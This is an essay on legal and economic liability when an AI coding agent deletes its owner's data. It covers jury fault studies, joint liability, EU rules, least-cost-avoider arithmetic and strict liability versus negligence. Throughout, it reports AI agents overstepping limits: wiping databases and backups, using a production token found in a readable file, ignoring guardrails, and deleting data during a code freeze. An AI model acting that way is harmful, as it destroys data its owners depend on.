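Jurors can't measure carelessness precisely. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in short invented cases. In one case, a shop owner manages a web server shared with a neighbour who runs a restaurant, and ignores two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The neighbour gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The AI system deletes the shop's data to free up space.

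On average, the participants gave the shop owner 41.2% of the fault, which would have let him recover more than half his loss. But of the 51 answers that the researchers compared with a 50% bar on recovery, 17 put his share between 50% and 70%, so at least a third of those participants would have left him with nothing in Tennessee. The participants answered alone and online, and a real jury might reach less scattered figures after discussing the evidence. An owner who had set the AI its task would probably recover less than the shop owner, who hadn't.

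Telling participants about such thresholds rarely changed their answers. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold the participant had just learned about, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who learned only rules without thresholds. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. In a 2012 study of real verdicts, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where doing so would defeat the claim. The cases in those states may have differed in other ways, so a firm whose share is 51% can't count on a jury to lower it.

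### When one company can't pay

Suppose no cap applies and the agent vendor cannot pay its $80,000 share. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the wholesaler bears the loss. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can collect everything the two companies owe from whichever one can pay. Some courts and legislatures instead divide the unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, including a claimant who was partly to blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), in which a California appeal court approved such a division between a claimant 20% at fault and a defendant 10% at fault.

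| Rule | Platform provider pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Missing share divided in proportion | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | $200,000 |

In the middle row, the wholesaler and the platform provider split the vendor's $80,000 in the ratio 50 to 30, so the wholesaler takes $50,000 and the platform provider $30,000.

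Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant who was more than 50% responsible. The wholesaler was itself 50% responsible, so neither the vendor nor the platform provider can exceed that threshold. Even if joint liability applied, a valid contractual cap of $2,400 on what the platform provider owes its customer would not rise because the vendor was insolvent.

Joint liability is hard on the platform provider, which was 30% at fault but pays $200,000, and whose claim against the insolvent vendor for the amount above its own share is worthless. Defenders of joint liability reply that somebody has to bear the vendor's share, and that the platform provider at least helped to cause the loss. This reply is more persuasive when the claimant did nothing wrong than it is here, where the claimant, the wholesaler, was the most careless of the three.

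### If the victim is a private person in the EU

As a company, the wholesaler couldn't claim under the EU's new product liability directive. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a family's photographs, and a technician charges €4,000 to recover them. If the owner proves that a product was defective, the companies can't rely on their liability caps, and a court that puts the owner's fault at 50% will award €2,000.

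If the agent and the platform's software were both defective, the owner could collect the whole €2,000 from either company, because Article 12(1) of the directive makes them jointly liable. If the vendor were insolvent, the owner could still collect the full amount from the platform. By the same reasoning, somebody who had spent $400,000 restoring private data would recover $200,000, though few people own data worth that much.

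### The case against each party

The wholesaler decided what the agent could reach, and no other party knew what the database was worth. If vendors had to pay for every deleted database, they would raise their prices, and customers who keep backups would subsidise those who don't. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* similarly traces the start of the PocketOS loss to the agent's production-level access. The agent found the token that gave it this access, but only because PocketOS had left the token in a readable file.

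The agent vendor and the model developer see mistakes across thousands of customers, so they can estimate a failure rate that no single customer can. They can also correct a fault for everyone with one update, whereas the wholesaler's backup protects only the wholesaler. An article in Lawfare argues that developers are generally best placed to reduce the risks of their products, because they choose the training data, model design and safeguards, and that they can spread the cost through their prices. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, takes a similar view in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, but adds that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm. *Governing AI Agents* suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to put it right. A large model developer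 does well on both, but a start-up selling an agent built on another company's model may not have the money.

A policy brief from interface, a think tank, draws a comparison with British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer and software developer as the vehicle takes over the driving. The argument is that people shouldn't be held responsible for something they can't effectively control. An agent's owner can't control which command the model issues but, unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, can decide which systems that command will reach.

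A host can make deletions reversible without predicting what any agent will do. Railway recovered PocketOS's data after a public outcry, so a host can presumably offer recovery as a routine service. The host's best defence is that it did exactly what an authenticated customer requested, and that some customers need their data deleted immediately.

### Crane's airbags

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed his suppliers. PC Gamer quotes his claim that the company's setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do". When someone objected that he was blaming everything except PocketOS, he compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags that fail to deploy "because they don't exist".

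The comparison is fair if a supplier sold a protection it didn't provide. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, so if PocketOS had them switched on, Crane's complaint is much like the driver's. The comparison is less fair to Railway, whose documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete its backups. Crane could have read that warning or tried restoring a backup, whereas a driver can't look inside the steering wheel.

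American courts hold a carmaker liable for the additional injury that a working safety feature, such as an airbag, would have prevented, even though the missing feature didn't cause the crash. Suppose that with soft delete the wholesaler would have lost only $20,000, from a morning's disruption. The missing safeguard would then account for $380,000 of the loss, even though the platform provider had nothing to do with the agent's decision to delete. Most states still reduce a driver's compensation if careless driving led to the crash. On that approach, Crane could be right that his suppliers owed him something even if PocketOS should bear part of the loss, as his critics say.

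Crane also called for stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower scopes, proper backups, simple recovery procedures and agents that obey their guardrails. His suppliers controlled most of these, but PocketOS could have made its own backups at any time.

### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This usually means putting the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. The Lawfare article applies that label to developers in general, but which party can avoid the loss most cheaply depends on the kind of accident.

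Suppose each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $400,000 in this way, so the expected loss per customer is $400 a year. The table gives invented costs for three precautions, each used alone.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Yearly cost per customer | Share of losses avoided | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | Platform provider | $20 | 70% | $120 | $140 |
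| Automatic check on destructive commands | Agent vendor | $20 | 40% | $240 | $260 |
| Separate, tested backups | Owner | $150 | 90% | $40 | $190 |

On these figures the platform provider is the least-cost avoider, although the owner's backups would avoid more of the loss. Relying on soft delete alone would still be a mistake. If the precautions fail independently, adding the vendor's check would cost another $20 and reduce the remaining loss from $120 to $72. The total would then be $112, the lowest of any combination.

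Adding backups as well would cost $150 a year and save the average customer only about $65, so it isn't worth it for them. A firm with a $4 million database would save $648, so it should pay for backups. Only the owner knows which kind of firm it is, and this is the best economic reason to leave the owner with part of the risk.

The ranking changes with the type of loss. Soft delete can't reverse a payment to the wrong supplier, so for that loss the least-cost avoider is probably the owner, who can set a daily payment limit.

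### What each rule does to care

With the caps in place, the platform provider can expect to pay at most $2.40 a year per customer and the vendor 48 cents. Neither would spend $20 on a precaution to avoid so little liability. The owner would buy backups to protect itself, and the total cost would be $190 instead of $112. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, also warns that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any that has no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention.

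Companies have other reasons to act. Railway introduced soft delete for its API within days of the PocketOS deletion, without a court order, presumably because it feared losing customers. But it acted only after a customer suffered a highly publicized loss. Buyers can compare monthly prices much more easily than they can compare what happens when a program deletes a volume.

A negligence rule with comparative fault and no caps would work better on these figures. A company would owe its share only if it had left out a reasonable precaution. If the vendor had already installed its check, the platform provider's 30% of the remaining loss would be $72 a year, well above the $20 cost of soft delete. With soft delete in place, the vendor's 20% would be $24, still more than its check costs. Once both companies had acted, the owner would bear what was left, so the firm with the $4 million database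 would still buy backups. This calculation assumes that courts can recognise reasonable precautions and that suing costs nothing, but a small firm may decide that even a good claim isn't worth the legal fees.

If the vendor had to pay in full however careless the wholesaler had been, the wholesaler would have little reason to keep backups or restrict its tokens. With no safeguards anywhere, the vendor would also expect to pay out $400 a year on a customer who pays it $480.

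### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a court can still reduce an award for the owner's carelessness. The rule mainly helps an owner by removing the need to prove what went wrong inside a company the owner can't inspect. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper, notes that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for a claimant to prove negligence, and regards a truly strict rule as a viable answer. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply strict or product liability to agents that work like simple tools. It also accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no usable evidence of how the person and the system worked together.

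The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a further argument for strict liability. Some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court can't name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Under negligence, the victim then bears the loss even though the developer chose to release the model.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that releasing a model with a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. He defends negligence mainly because AI models benefit many people besides those who pay for them. A developer that had to pay for all the harm, but couldn't charge for all the benefit, might withhold useful features such as medical diagnosis. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) also leans towards negligence, because more autonomous agents resemble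 services more than products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can fail when a company faces bankruptcy. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might avoid liability altogether by taking more care. A small agent vendor could be in a similar position. If one faulty update deleted the databases of 1,000 firms like the wholesaler, the losses would reach $400 million.

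Both sides focus mostly on harm to outsiders, and some of their arguments are weaker when the victim is the customer. The wholesaler receives much of the agent's benefit, so the vendor can charge for that benefit and for the risk. On the other hand, the wholesaler chose to use the agent, unlike a stranger whose computer the agent attacks. The wholesaler also decides how often the agent works on live data, and would have less reason to limit that work if the vendor paid for every accident.

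The two rules may differ little in practice. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that product liability for defective designs has moved closer to negligence, because claimants often have to show a reasonable alternative design. Ramakrishnan would bring negligence closer to product liability by letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. An agent that deletes a database during a code freeze is a similar case, but the case is less clear when an agent picks the wrong volume during an authorised clean-up.

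For the wholesaler, the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less than the other obstacles. If a legislature adopted strict liability but left the caps in place, the wholesaler would still recover no more than $2,880. The economic loss rule could also bar either kind of claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a duty of care when an agent violates clear expectations of safety, even if the harm is purely financial. That change would help owners more than a switch to strict liability.

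He also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. Anthropic's study of approval prompts, for instance, is useful both to owners deciding how to supervise an agent and to lawyers seeking evidence against Anthropic. *Operational Agency* (2026) would treat a developer as knowing about any danger identified in its own tool's logs. By itself, this rule would reward a company for keeping poor logs. *Acting with AI* would remedy this by counting inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a defective design.

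### The nearest human

Suppose an engineer at the wholesaler clicked "approve" before the agent deleted the database. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the engineer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish warned that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly complains that the supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability while the designer of the component that caused the error isn't.

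The warning applies better to the engineer than to the firm. The engineer may have seen only a volume's identifier, in the fiftieth prompt of the day. *Operational Agency* would judge a user by what was known or knowable about the agent's risks, and the engineer could learn very little from such a prompt. The firm's managers had much longer to restrict the token and arrange a backup, so their excuse is weaker.

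The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that ruling out legal fault by an AI system can shift blame to the people involved. In the first round, participants could assign fault to the AI, and 36% did so at least once. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants now gave more blame to the victim or the user. Much of this increase came from scaling up everyone's share in proportion. The researchers could adjust for that in 95 answers, and in 26 of those the victim or user still received more blame than proportional scaling would give.

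When an agent harms its owner, the owner is usually both the victim and the user, so both shifts reduce the owner's compensation. A juror might at first assign 40% of the fault to the wholesaler, 16% to the vendor, 24% to the platform provider and 20% to the agent. If the vendor took on the agent's share, the wholesaler would stay at 40% and recover $240,000. If the juror instead divided the agent's share among the other three in proportion to their fault, the wholesaler would rise to 50%, the vendor to 20% and the platform provider to 30%. The wholesaler would then recover $200,000, or nothing in Tennessee, where a 50% share of the fault bars recovery.

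Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, but recognise that it can't help when the blame has shifted to the victim. They also discuss treating the agent as an employee of the company that deployed the AI system, which would make that company take on the agent's entire share of fault. This could hurt the owner here, because the agent was working for the wholesaler. If a court treated the wholesaler as the employer, it would add the agent's 20% to the wholesaler's 40%, and at 60% the wholesaler would recover nothing in Texas either.
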